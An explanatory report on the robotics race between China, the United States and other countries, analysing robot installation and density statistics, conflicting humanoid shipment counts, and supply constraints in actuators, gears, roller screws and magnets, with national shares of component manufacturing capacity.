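# Which factors decide the robotics race between nations: components, on-board computing, energy and willingness to deploy

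## What is the robotics race, and how do we tell who is ahead?

The robotics race is the competition between countries, above all China and the United States, to build robots and put them to work in very large numbers. Japan, South Korea and Germany also compete, and by one common measure they are well ahead of both. There is no agreed definition of winning. A country's lead can be judged by how many robots its companies make, how many its factories use, or how many it has per worker, and these measures give different leaders.

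Most robots at work today are industrial robots, the programmable arms and similar machines that weld, paint, lift and assemble in factories. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, counts them every year, and nearly all national comparisons rely on its World Robotics reports. Service robots work outside manufacturing, where they carry goods around warehouses, guide visitors and clean floors. Companies and institutions bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, according to an IFR release published on LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). A humanoid robot has a roughly human body plan, on legs or wheels, and is intended for varied tasks in places built for people. The IFR reports humanoids along with service robots, although many of their makers intend them for factories.

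A robot counts as produced once a robot maker has assembled it from suppliers' motors, gearboxes, sensors, batteries and chips. It counts as shipped when it leaves for a customer. It counts as installed after the customer, or a specialist firm, has given it a gripper, programmed it and made the workplace safe around it. Even an installed robot may stand idle or need a person to control it. A robot does useful work when it reliably does a job that somebody would otherwise have to do, at a cost the owner can afford.

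Governments care mostly because robots let a country maintain its output with fewer workers. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reported that the IFR expects an ageing population and the resulting labour shortages to keep driving Chinese demand. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 treats robots as a source of growth. In the United States, the IFR points to a lack of skilled labour and companies bringing factories home as reasons for demand, according to The Robot Report's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026).

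Armies are also interested in robots. Footage that emerged in late 2026 appears to show a humanoid from Norinco, a state-backed Chinese weapons company, crawling under barbed wire and dropping a mock explosive charge. El Salvador's president shared a video of a robot dog shooting alongside his country's soldiers in Haiti. *China tech war expands to humanoid robots* (2026) describes both and adds that nobody has said whether the Norinco machine can act on its own or how many exist. Dual use is a bigger worry than that one machine, since soldiers can also use commercial robots. Both Washington and Beijing have cited national security in restricting the trade.

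### Factory robots: who installs the most

Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. The operational stock, the number of robots still working at the end of the year, rose 9% to a record 5 million. These figures come from the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the September 2026 summary of its World Robotics 2026 report. The table shows installation figures from that summary alongside the latest robot densities, for 2024, from the IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026).

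| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change on 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 166 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% | 307 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 446 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,220 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 449 |

China installed 59% of the world's new robots, about nine times as many as the United States. The United States moved up to second place only because installations in Japan fell; at its 2024 level of roughly 45,000, Japan would still be ahead. Installations also fell in most of Europe, including by 11% in Italy and 15% in Spain. Among the smaller markets, installations rose by 15% in India to almost 10,500 and by 38% in Brazil to almost 4,300. The IFR thinks the increase in Brazil most likely came from Chinese carmakers building plants there.

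Chinese makers sold 195,000 of the 354,000 robots installed in Chinese factories in 2025, or 55%, down from 57% a year earlier. Their sales grew by 15%, but foreign suppliers' sales in China grew by 27%. The common view that Chinese brands are steadily displacing foreign ones therefore does not fit 2025. Xinhua noted that installations rose by 38% in the car industry and by 44% in metal and machinery. If foreign brands are strong in those industries, that may partly explain their faster growth.

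Production is a less reliable measure than installation. *China's Industrial Robot Installations Rose 5% Last Year Amid Global Decline* (Liu, 2025) reports that China produced 556,000 industrial robots in 2024, while sales were 302,000 and installations, as counted by the IFR, were about 290,000. Exports are unlikely to explain all of the gap between output and installations, because China became a net exporter of industrial robots only in 2025, according to *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments* (People's Daily Online, 2026). A broader Chinese definition of "industrial robot" may explain some of it. Whatever the cause, comparing Chinese output with American installations greatly overstates China's lead.

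### Robot density, and why China's fell from 470 to 166

Robot density is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) ranks South Korea first, the United States eighth and China 22nd. Its earlier report, *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024), ranked China third for 2023, with 470 robots per 10,000 workers against 295 for the United States, and that comparison was widely repeated.

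China's robot stock rose over that period, from about 1.76 million at the end of 2023 to about 2 million a year later. The density fell because the IFR changed the number of workers it divided by. Dividing the published stock by the published density and multiplying by 10,000 gives that number. Michael did this in *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, before the IFR made its correction, and got about 37 million workers. The IFR's then president had given the same number in the federation's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density*. It is close to the count in China's statistical yearbook of manufacturing employees in "urban non-private units", a category left over from the planned economy that excludes private and rural companies. China's 2023 economic census found 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed. Using the 105 million, Michael calculated a density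 of 167 robots per 10,000 employees.

In April 2026 the IFR published its own revision, 166, and attributed it to "updated labor market data" from China's statistics bureau. The two numbers are for different years, although they appear to match. Two million robots at a density of 166 imply about 120 million workers, so the IFR seems to have included the self-employed. If it had counted only employees, China's density for 2024 would be about 190. This slightly affects the comparison with the United States, whose implied workforce of 12.9 million matches a payroll count, which excludes the self-employed, but China has the lower density either way.

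The revision also lowered the world average, from 162 for 2023 to 132 for 2024, so comparing the two releases gives the false impression that automation fell.

Robot density is a flawed measure even with the right divisor. Singapore ranks second because it has few factory workers, and South Korea scores high in large part because of its electronics and car industries, the two that buy the most robots. Density also rises when factories lay people off, even if they buy no robots.

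Relative to the size of its manufacturing workforce, China is installing robots at about the same rate as the United States. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, or roughly 30 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers. The United States installed 38,500, which is also roughly 30 per 10,000, and Japan installed about 36 per 10,000 in a bad year. China started from a lower base, and its manufacturing workforce is some nine times as large as the American one. Jeff Burnstein, president of the American trade group A3, told The Robot Report that at its present pace China is likely to advance quickly in the density ranking. He is right in percentage terms. China's density grew by 17% in 2024 and the American one by about 4%, and if both rates held, China would catch up with the United States around 2030. But China added only about 24 robots per 10,000 workers that year, compared with 12 in the United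 States, and if both countries kept adding robots at that pace, catching up would take until the mid-2030s.

The best measure depends on the question. Total installations show how large a market a country offers its parts makers and how much experience its engineers gain. Density shows how far robots have already taken over factory work. China is far ahead in total installations but some way behind in density.

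### Counting humanoids

Humanoids are too new for an established census, and the counts for 2025 differ almost threefold. The IFR counted about 7,000 sold worldwide, including only full-size machines, taller than 140 cm. The market research firm IDC counted around 18,000 shipped, according to CGTN's *IDC report* (2026). Height explains much of the difference. AgiBot of Shanghai, first in IDC's ranking, shipped about 5,200 humanoids that year, and only 1,300 of them were full-size. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) mentions a much smaller model, the 94 cm Bumi from the Chinese startup Noetix. The same article cites Omdia's total of roughly 13,000. Morgan Stanley's range is 13,000 to 16,000, according to The Next Web's *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide*.

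All the estimates show very fast growth. The research firm Smart Analytics Global estimated that 19,100 humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the figure at more than 22,000. IDC counted nearly 25,000, more than in all of 2025, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026).

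China's share of these totals is the most quoted figure, usually given as 85% or 97%. *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) cites 85%, from the bank Barclays. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) gives both "eight out of every ten" and 97% within two paragraphs.

| China's share | Period | Share of what | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 80% | a year, apparently 2025 | humanoids produced | Xinhua |
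| about 85% | 2025 | humanoids of Chinese make (Barclays) | Chan |
| about 90% | 2025 | humanoids from Chinese firms (Morgan Stanley) | The Next Web |
| 77.9% | first half of 2026 | humanoids "shipped" by China (IDC) | TechNode |
| over 85% | first half of 2026 | humanoids bought by Chinese customers (Smart Analytics Global) | TechRepublic |
| over 97% | first half of 2026 | humanoids from Chinese makers (Smart Analytics Global) | TechRepublic |

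Barclays's 85% is the share of humanoids made by Chinese companies in 2025, while Smart Analytics Global's 85% is the share bought in China in early 2026. Chinese companies' share of production rose from 85 or 90% to 97% partly because they raised output faster than anyone else, and partly because the later figure comes from a different research firm. The gap between 97% and 85% within the same half-year is roughly the share of the world's humanoids that Chinese companies sold abroad.

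IDC's 77.9% is harder to interpret, but it is probably the share of robots that stayed in China. If it were the share made by Chinese companies, companies outside China would have shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in six months. That is hard to reconcile with Omdia's finding, reported by Chan, that American firms such as Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer in all of 2025. China's share of humanoid models is lower, at a little over half the world's total, according to Global Times' *China has over 400 humanoid robot models, surpassing half of global supply* (2026).

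### The forecast of 100,000

Many accounts of the race now say that China will have 100,000 new humanoids in 2026. The figure comes from a press conference in Shanghai on 7 July 2026, where Gan Xiaobin, a deputy department director at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, said that output should exceed 100,000 that year, according to Xinhua's *China's output of humanoid robot to exceed 100,000 this year* (2026). The Chinese version, *今年我国人形机器人整机产量有望突破10万台* (Gong and Zhou, 2026), specifies *zhengji chanliang*, the output of complete machines, so Gan was forecasting production, not sales or the number of robots at work.

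Later that month a vice-minister, Ke Jixin, gave the figures behind the forecast: about 20,000 humanoids made in 2025, more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026 and over 100,000 expected for the whole year (Liu, 2026, *人形机器人将迎产业化关键节点 预计全年产量超过10万台*). A third official repeated the forecast on 19 October (Zhang, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*). All three statements come from the same ministry, so they count as one source.

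Outside forecasts are much lower. Smart Analytics Global expects shipments to approach 60,000 worldwide in 2026, and Counterpoint expects more than 50,000. For the first half of the year, the ministry's count of robots made in China was already about twice the number that research firms found shipped worldwide. Some of those robots may still have been in warehouses. China also has more than 140 humanoid makers, and research firms may miss the small ones or use a stricter definition.

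*China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) covers an industry report that adds to the confusion by giving 40,000 as the number *shipped* and 97% as China's share. Somebody appears to have taken the ministry's production figure, called it shipments and attached a percentage from a different count.

### How many of them do useful work?

According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% of the humanoid robots shipped in early 2026 went to entertainment, research and "data production", in which robots perform tasks so that engineers can record the movements and train AI models on them. About 19% went to reception and other service jobs, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Factories and warehouses around the world received about 4,000 humanoids in six months. At the 2025 rate, factories install about 300,000 industrial robots in the same time.

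Smart Analytics Global gives a higher estimate, with industrial and commercial uses making up over 70% of shipments. Counterpoint's figures come to only 37% even with all service robots included, so Smart Analytics Global must be defining "commercial" broadly, perhaps counting robots that companies rent out for shows. Other evidence favours the lower estimate. The IFR found that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and that the robots often need a remote human operator. CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026) reports that, according to the IFR, institutions and companies bought most of that year's 7,000 to develop AI models. Chan describes a household robot in Beijing that sorts shoes and folds clothes but comes with a human cleaner.

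Recordings from robots in data centres of this kind may make later robots better, but for now these robots save nobody any labour. China clearly leads in making and shipping humanoids. No country has much of a lead yet in humanoids that do useful work, because there are so few of them. The operational stock of industrial robots is still the best guide to how much work robots do in a country.

### Four factors and the binding constraint

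A shortage of any of four things could hold a country back. The first is parts, above all actuators, which combine a motor, gearing, bearings, sensor and electronics to move a robot's joints. The second is edge compute, the chips inside the robot that run its AI models and control software. The third is energy, both to charge the robots and to run the factories that make them. The fourth is deployment willingness, which is how readily a country's laws, government, firms, workers and public allow and encourage the use of robots.

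The scarcest of these factors limits how many robots a country can deploy, and strength in the others does not make up for it. Suppose a country could make joints for 100,000 humanoids a year, buy chips for 300,000 and power a million, but had customers for only 40,000. It would put 40,000 to work, and a new joint factory would not raise that number. Customers are the binding constraint in this example, because deployment would rise if there were more of them but not if there were more joints, chips or power. If customers became plentiful, joints would become the binding constraint.

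The factors also affect one another, which makes it harder to tell which one is limiting progress. Some of the experts Chan cites believe that Chinese demand for humanoids already lags behind the capacity to build them. Chibo Tang, an investor in robotics startups, told Chan that these companies cannot really move to mass production without large-scale demand. In that case, a shortage of customers now would also limit the supply of parts later.

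## Which parts of a robot's joints are hard to make, and why?

Most of the parts that humanoid makers struggle to buy are inside the joints. Every powered joint has an actuator, either rotary or linear. A rotary actuator turns the joint directly, as in a shoulder or wrist. A linear actuator pushes and pulls a rod that bends the joint. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has 14 of each in its body, according to humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026), a market study. Factory arms use rotary actuators for nearly all their joints.

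McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* sees a high risk of shortages in precision gearboxes, roller screws, compact linear guides, rare-earth magnets and force sensors. It rates the risk as low for motors, standard bearings and power electronics, which factories already make in huge numbers for electric cars and other machines. Elon Musk was therefore only partly right when he told analysts in July 2026 that Optimus would be the hardest product Tesla had ever had to make in volume, since all its parts are new and Tesla has no ready-made suppliers, as Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports.

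### What is inside an actuator

The motor does the work. Current in its copper coils creates a magnetic field, which pulls on permanent magnets attached to the rotor and spins it. A motor small enough to fit in an elbow spins thousands of times a minute with little turning force, or torque, whereas an elbow has to move slowly and lift things. The reducer, a precision gearbox, trades the speed for torque:

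output torque = motor torque × gear ratio × efficiency

Suppose a motor delivers a torque of 1 newton-metre (N·m), about what a 100-gram weight exerts at the end of a metre-long lever. With a gear ratio of 100:1 and an efficiency of 80%, the joint delivers 1 × 100 × 0.8 = 80 N·m, enough to hold up about 16 kg half a metre from the joint, ignoring the weight of the arm. But the joint turns a hundred times more slowly than the motor, so 3,000 turns a minute become 30.

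A strain-wave gear, also called a harmonic drive or harmonic reducer, achieves such a ratio in one compact stage. The motor turns an oval plug, the wave generator, inside a thin-walled steel cup, the flexspline, which has teeth on the outside. The plug bends the cup into an oval, so its teeth mesh with a rigid outer ring at two opposite points. The ring has slightly more teeth than the cup, say 202 against 200. Each time the plug turns once, the cup turns backward by two teeth, or a hundredth of a turn.

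Planetary gearboxes are simpler, with a central gear that drives several others around it inside a toothed ring. These gearboxes are tough and efficient, but a single stage rarely gives a ratio much above 10:1. In a cycloidal reducer, an off-centre shaft makes a lobed disc wobble inside a ring of pins, and the disc advances by one lobe with each turn of the shaft. Many lobes share the load, so the gearbox tolerates shocks well. The "RV" reducer puts a planetary stage in front of a cycloidal one.

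Most of the world's industrial robots use cycloidal and RV reducers, but humanoid.guide finds that humanoids rarely do because these reducers are too heavy. Weight matters far more in a humanoid, which has to carry its own joints, than in an arm bolted to a factory floor. However, Jamestown Foundation's *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware* reports that humanoids use RV reducers in their legs, hips and shoulders.

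A linear actuator uses a screw in place of the gearbox. In a planetary roller screw, several threaded rollers sit between a central screw and the nut around it. The motor turns either the screw or the nut, and the other moves in a straight line. The force is 2π × motor torque × efficiency ÷ the distance the screw advances per turn. With the same 1 N·m motor, an efficiency of 80% and an advance of 2 mm per turn, the force is about 2,500 newtons, roughly the weight of 250 kg. A ball screw does the same job with steel balls, but a roller screw can carry more load in the same space because each roller touches many threads at once, while a ball touches the thread at a point.

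Several smaller parts complete the actuator. Bearings carry the weight of the limb so the gears do not have to. An encoder measures the joint's angle. The driver board switches current through the coils in step with the encoder's readings, often correcting the motion a thousand times a second or more. A force sensor measures how hard the joint is pushing, usually by detecting the slight bending of a piece of metal.

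Modern joints often have two encoders, one on the motor and one on the output. The difference between their readings shows how far the gearbox has twisted under load, and engineers can calculate the force from that twist if they know how stiff the gearbox is. According to humanoid.guide, one supplier now markets the second encoder as a replacement for a force sensor.

### Backlash, fatigue and low gear ratios

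Gear teeth need a little room to move past one another. When the motor reverses, it has to take up this gap before the joint moves, and this lost motion is called backlash. A tenth of a degree of backlash at the shoulder can shift a hand 70 cm away by about 1.2 mm, enough to miss a small screw hole. Strain-wave gears suit arms because many of their teeth mesh at once, which leaves almost no backlash. The usual gear ratios are 50:1 to 160:1 in the arms and 5:1 to 10:1 in the legs, according to humanoid.guide.

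The flexible cup is also the weak point of the strain-wave gear. It bends twice with every turn of the motor, so at 3,000 turns a minute it bends 360,000 times an hour, or a billion times in about 2,800 hours. A robot's joints seldom run at full speed for long, but with repeated bending any flaw in the steel can grow into a crack. A fall or a hard step can also damage the teeth.

Walking is also hard on a highly geared joint because the shock of each footstep travels back through the gearbox and has to spin the motor. The motor's resistance to this grows with the square of the gear ratio, so its rotor acts as if it were 10,000 times as heavy at 100:1, but only 64 times as heavy at 8:1. Many makers therefore give the legs large, flat motors and low-ratio planetary gears, called quasi-direct drive. This lets the leg yield slightly on landing, and the motor current roughly indicates the force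 on the joint, which can save the cost of a force sensor.

With less gearing, the motor has to produce more torque. To deliver 80 N·m at the joint through an 8:1 gearbox, it must produce about 10.5 N·m, even at 95% efficiency. Heat in the coils rises with the square of the torque, so such a joint can overheat when the robot crouches or holds a heavy box. Roller screws are better at these tasks, and makers of robots meant to carry heavy loads tend to use them in the legs, as Tesla did. But roller screws are stiff, so software has to soften the step when the foot lands.

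No one yet knows how long these joints will last in daily use. humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Robot Supply Chain* puts the average time between failures at 2,000 to 5,000 hours for humanoids, compared with 50,000 to 62,000 for mature industrial robots. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) lists bearing wear during continuous walking as an unanswered question.

### Why the parts take so long to make

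A gear starts as a steel blank. A lathe turns it to shape, and a second machine cuts the teeth by hobbing, with a rotating worm-shaped cutter, or by skiving, with a cutter that resembles a gear. Heat treatment then hardens the steel so the teeth resist wear, but it also warps the part slightly. For the most precise parts, a grinding machine has to remove this distortion, a few hundredths of a millimetre or less at a time. *Humanoid Robots are Moving Fast. Your Manufacturing Partner Should Too*, by the machine builder EMAG, lists separate machines for turning, hobbing, skiving and several kinds of grinding, so a gear factory needs a whole line of them.

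The nut of a roller screw is especially hard to make because its thread is on the inside. The grinding wheel has to fit into the hole on a slender shaft, which bends if the operator cuts too fast. Small thread errors cause vibration, inaccurate movement and early wear, according to MTDCNC's *Junker grinding and threading technologies power precision motion in humanoid robotics*.

A humanoid.guide study predicts that thread grinding will limit output through 2027 or 2028, with lead times of up to 14 months. According to the study, one precision grinding machine makes only six to eight wave generators a day, or about 2,000 a year. China shipped 1.4 million strain-wave gears for robots in 2025, according to a consultancy's estimate in Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026). At the study's rate, the wave generators alone would have occupied 600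 to 800 machines all year. Chinese factories may have that many, but more likely the study's figure describes the most demanding work and other producers have faster methods.

Testing also takes time. Gearbox makers need precise measuring equipment, and their customers run long trials before approving a new supplier. Each sensor that measures force and torque in all three directions needs careful calibration, and McKinsey notes that little of the production of these sensors is automated.

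A company that wants to expand must also obtain machine tools and find people who can run them. Chinese producers of RV reducers import about 90% of their equipment, mostly from Japan, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The Body Problem's *Sinew*, an essay on American dependence on foreign robot parts, lists training in the precision trades as an investment the United States needs. A new factory can buy a lathe more easily than it can gain experience, because someone has to learn how each batch of steel changes shape in the furnace and how to correct for a worn grinding wheel.

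Estimates of how long it takes to add capacity are fairly consistent. An actuator line takes 18 to 24 months to commission once funded, and customers' approval takes 12 to 18 months, according to Live in the Future's *Every Humanoid Robot Maker Announced a Factory. Nobody Announced Enough Actuators*. If the two overlap, the total is two to three years. Roland Berger estimates that lower-tier suppliers already testing their parts need at least one to two years to reach mass production. In January 2026, the Korean car-parts company Hyundai Mobis announced an actuator factory planned for 2028. Nate Evans, a manufacturing executive quoted in The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet, not the model*, also says that new capacity takes "years, not quarters", though he works for a parts supplier and gains if buyers worry about shortages.

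Some of the delay comes from methods that suit small batches. *世界机器人大会上，专家热议* (张, 2026) reports that Schaeffler, a German supplier of bearings and actuators, now stamps a reducer part that the industry usually machines. The head of its Chinese business added that assembling a single joint still takes dozens of bolts. Assembling a robot from finished joints is much quicker. Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026* reports that a line in Foshan, in southern China, completes one humanoid every 30 minutes and aims for 10,000 a year. It names actuators, gearboxes and magnets as the limits on the line's output.

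### What the joints cost

McKinsey estimated in 2026 that a humanoid's parts cost between $30,000 and $150,000. Actuators make up 40 to 60% of that cost, sensors 10 to 20%, computing and control 10 to 15%, and the structure and the battery 5 to 10% each. McKinsey also puts the reducer, or gearbox, at 30 to 50% of the actuator's cost. Multiplying the two ranges means reducers account for 12 to 30% of the cost of the robot's parts, or $6,000 to $15,000 in a humanoid with $50,000 of parts.

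These are a consultancy's estimates, and no humanoid maker publishes a full list of its actuators and their costs to check them against. Roland Berger, another consultancy, has made a projection for 2035. The research firm Interact Analysis gave a range in RoboticsTomorrow's *Joint actuators* (2025), and Schaeffler, which sells actuators, gave a figure in Machine Design's *Integrated Actuation is Key to Affordable Humanoids*.

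| Estimate | Which robot | Actuators' share of parts cost |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | humanoids today | 40–60% |
| Roland Berger | advanced model in 2035, $11,000 of parts | 36%, or 49% with hands |
| Roland Berger | entry-level model in 2035, $3,900 of parts | 32%, or 41% with hands |
| Interact Analysis, in RoboticsTomorrow | high-end model with five-fingered hands | over 30% |
| Interact Analysis, in RoboticsTomorrow | some basic models without such hands | over 50% |
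| Schaeffler, in Machine Design | humanoids in general | about 50% |

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. A hand contains many small motors, so an analyst can list it as an actuator or as a separate item. When hands, chips and sensors cost more, the body's joints make up a smaller share of the robot's cost, even if their price stays the same. Roland Berger's figures are lower partly because they are for 2035, when the consultancy expects actuators to be much cheaper. Actuators are still the most expensive group of parts in every estimate, so a shortage of them would affect a robot's price more than a shortage of batteries would.

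### How many actuators would the forecasts require?

Optimus has 28 body joints, each with its own actuator, so 100,000 humanoids like it would need 2.8 million actuators, and a million would need 28 million. McKinsey gives a range of 20 to 40 main actuators per robot, or 2 to 4 million for 100,000 robots. The latest Optimus hands add 50 small actuators per robot, which would bring the total for 100,000 Optimus robots to 7.8 million.

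Most industrial arms have four to six joints, so the 600,000 or so robots that factories installed in 2025 contained roughly 2.4 to 3.6 million joints. The 100,000 humanoids that the Chinese ministry forecasts for 2026 would need about that many. A million humanoids would need around ten times as many, and most of those joints would have to be lighter than the ones in a large factory arm.

Live in the Future adds up companies' targets for 2028, about 260,000 humanoids, and estimates that they would require 7.4 million actuators. It compares this with a capacity of 1.5 to 2 million, some of it in factories not yet built, and concludes that the industry faces a severe shortage. The demand figure is rough. Companies may well miss their targets, but the estimate allows only ten actuators for each of Boston Dynamics' Atlas robots, counting mainly the legs and hips.

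The capacity figure for Harmonic Drive Systems, the Japanese company that leads the market in strain-wave gears, looks too low at 200,000 to 300,000 units a year. According to The Body Problem, one of the company's plants alone reached a capacity of 220,000 a month in 2022, or about 2.6 million a year. These are gears, not finished actuators, and factory robots already use many of them, but the gearbox is supposed to be the scarce part.

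China's production provides another check on Live in the Future's figure for world capacity. The ministry counted more than 40,000 humanoids made in the first half of 2026. With only 20 joints each, they would have needed 800,000 actuators in six months, a rate that would use up that entire capacity. The count may be too high, and many Chinese models are small, with weaker and cheaper joints. Even so, the industry can probably supply joints for 100,000 humanoids a year if many of them are simple machines.

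Building a million robots a year would take far more strain-wave gears than the current supply. If half of each robot's 28 joints used them, those robots would need 14 million gears, ten times what China shipped for all kinds of robots in 2025. A forecast in Global Times puts Chinese shipments at 20.7 million in 2030. That would be enough, but to reach it suppliers would have to order machines and start building years before the robots exist.

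McKinsey explains that suppliers will not pay for dedicated production lines while orders are small, and that robots remain too expensive to attract large orders while their parts are made in small batches. The Body Problem argues that low production volume, not access to components, holds American robot makers back. This is convincing for strain-wave gears, which several companies know how to make, but less so for roller screws. Waits of up to 14 months suggest that buyers already want more precision grinding than existing machines can do.

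Some companies have started to commit to large volumes of actuators. Hyundai Mobis plans to make 350,000 a year by 2028. Figure AI, which designs its own joints, wants to scale up to 100,000 robots and 3 million actuators over four years, or 30 per robot. Schaeffler has agreed to supply Humanoid, a London startup, with more than half of its joint actuators until 2031. The Next Web puts that contract at a seven-digit number of units. Long contracts like this give a supplier a reason to buy machines.

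Repairs could push demand above all of these estimates. A robot that works 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, runs for 4,800 hours, so at humanoid.guide's failure rates it would break down about once or twice a year. Advanced hands last less than a year in heavy use, according to Roland Berger. If owners had to replace the Optimus hands every year, a fleet of 100,000 robots would need 5 million small actuators a year for replacements alone.

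### Designs that avoid the scarce parts

Engineers can design around most of these shortages by giving up some performance. Many robots' legs already use quasi-direct drive, which needs neither a strain-wave gear nor a roller screw. Schaeffler's new rotary actuator also uses planetary gears, which more factories can make. In arms, the difficulty with planetary gears is backlash. If makers could reduce it enough, these gears would compete seriously with strain-wave gears.

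Cycloidal reducers are another option, since they have wider industrial uses and are easier to make in quantity. Roland Berger expects humanoid makers to pair them with axial-flux motors, which are flat and produce high torque for their weight, but thinks both need another one to three years to mature. MarketPublishers' *Global Humanoid Robot Roller Screw Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* suggests that ball screws could replace roller screws in joints that carry little load. Many designers put the motors for the hand in the forearm and pull the fingers with cords that work like tendons. This leaves room for bigger motors, but the cords stretch over time.

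Hydraulic joints, which use oil pressure, need neither gears nor screws. Boston Dynamics switched Atlas from hydraulic to electric actuators in 2024, and the Canadian company Sanctuary AI is "the lone hydraulic holdout", according to humanoid.guide.

The magnets are harder to replace. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but they are much weaker, so a motor with them has to be bigger or produce less torque. A humanoid needs only about 3 kg of rare-earth magnets by Live in the Future's estimate, and a million humanoids a year would take less than 2% of world output. The risk is that nearly all of that output comes from China.

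## Which countries make these parts, and how much do they need each other?

The world depends on a single country more for magnets than for any other part. China has 90% of the capacity to make the permanent magnets in robot motors, according to McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge*, while Japan and the United States have 3% each. For the other parts McKinsey measured, China has 30 to 40% of the capacity, which is more than any other country has, but most of the capacity is outside China.

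The table's share for motors also comes from McKinsey, as quoted in China Daily's *Global robot supply chains remain deeply interwoven* (2026). The ball screw figure comes from *Embodied AI* (2026) by Chang, Arcesati and Junusova of MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China.

| Part | China's share | Other shares | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent magnets | 90% | Japan 3%, United States 3%, others 4% | capacity |
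| Precision bearings | 40% | Japan 25%, Germany 20%, others 15% | capacity |
| Encoders and position sensors | 40% | Japan 30%, Germany 15%, others 15% | capacity |
| Motors | 35% | – | probably capacity |
| Driver boards and power electronics | 30% | Japan 20%, South Korea 15%, others 35% | capacity |
| Special ball screws for precise positioning | at most 10% | 90% from Schaeffler (Germany), THK and NSK (both Japan) | supply by company, probably sales |

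Capacity is what factories could make in a year, so these shares do not show how much each country sells or how good its parts are. They are rough, round numbers. They probably include parts for cars and other machines, because few factories make bearings or motors only for humanoids. They also seem to count factories by location, so a German company's bearing plant in China would count as Chinese.

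McKinsey names companies but gives no national shares for strain-wave gears and planetary roller screws, two of the hardest parts to make. For gears, it lists Japan's Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco and "emerging" Chinese makers such as Leaderdrive. For roller screws, it lists Sweden's SKF and a few Asian suppliers.

### What the "63 percent" counts

One widely repeated figure makes China look more dominant than the table does. Chang and colleagues write that China controls 63% of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid parts. CIW's *China Holds 63% of Global Humanoid Robot Supply Chain* presents that number as a share of the supply chain itself, not of the companies in it.

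Both cite *The Humanoid 100*, a report from early 2025 in which the bank Morgan Stanley listed about 100 companies for investors interested in humanoids. The list includes only publicly traded companies, and each counts once, however many parts it makes, if any. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, is on it. Morgan Stanley confirmed that 52% of the companies were involved in humanoids and thought the rest might get involved.

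Only 37 of the companies on the list are Chinese, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *SZ robotics firm makes Morgan Stanley's 'Humanoid 100' list* (2025), so the 63% figure cannot describe the whole list. It also doesn't seem to fit the list's "Body" group, which covers parts. CIW counts 64 companies in that group, and 63% of 64 is 40, more than all the Chinese companies on the list. The figure must refer to some other selection, perhaps only the parts makers already working on humanoids.

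Robotics and Automation News (2025) cites another figure from the same report, that 56% of the companies involved in humanoids are in China. A separate, newer Morgan Stanley list has 56 Chinese companies out of 100, as Sun notes in *Nine out of Every Ten Humanoid Robots Worldwide* (2026). The newer list concentrates on hardware, where China is strongest, so the increase from 37 to 56 is not evidence that Chinese companies gained ground. All of these figures count companies, so they support the claim that China has many suppliers but don't measure its share of the world's supply.

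### Electric cars, short distances and large orders

The usual explanation for China's strength is its electric-car industry. An electric car has a permanent-magnet motor, electronics that switch the current, precision bearings, sensors and a battery, and a humanoid needs smaller versions of the same parts. A company that already makes them for cars has the machines, suppliers and experience to lower its costs quickly as robot orders grow. Some carmakers also make robots. The Chinese carmaker GAC uses batteries derived from those in its cars in its GoMate robot, and XPeng's humanoid, Iron, navigates with sensors and software from self-driving cars, according to Chang and colleagues.

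This explanation fits some parts but not all. Robots and electric cars use similar power electronics, yet China has only 30% of the capacity to make them, its lowest share in McKinsey's figures. Its share is highest in magnets, mainly because it mines about 69% of the world's rare earths and refines an even larger share. Force sensors have almost no equivalent in cars, but Chang and colleagues say one Chinese company, Link-Touch, has over 70% of the market for the kind that measures force and torque in all directions. They do not say which market, but it is probably China's, since McKinsey names the American company ATI and the Danish company OnRobot as leading suppliers.

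Having suppliers nearby also speeds up design, because engineers have to build a robot, find out what breaks, change a part and build it again. In Hangzhou, Ningbo, Shenzhen and Suzhou, a robot maker can often find motors, circuit boards, gears, sensors and batteries close by, according to McKinsey's analysis in China Daily. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* gives the example of drones. DJI, in Shenzhen, could get a part from a local factory within hours. Its American competitor GoPro designed its drone in California and had it built in Asia, so each new version took several weeks. GoPro's drone came out in 2016 with a shorter battery life and a fault that sometimes cut its power, and the company later stopped making drones.

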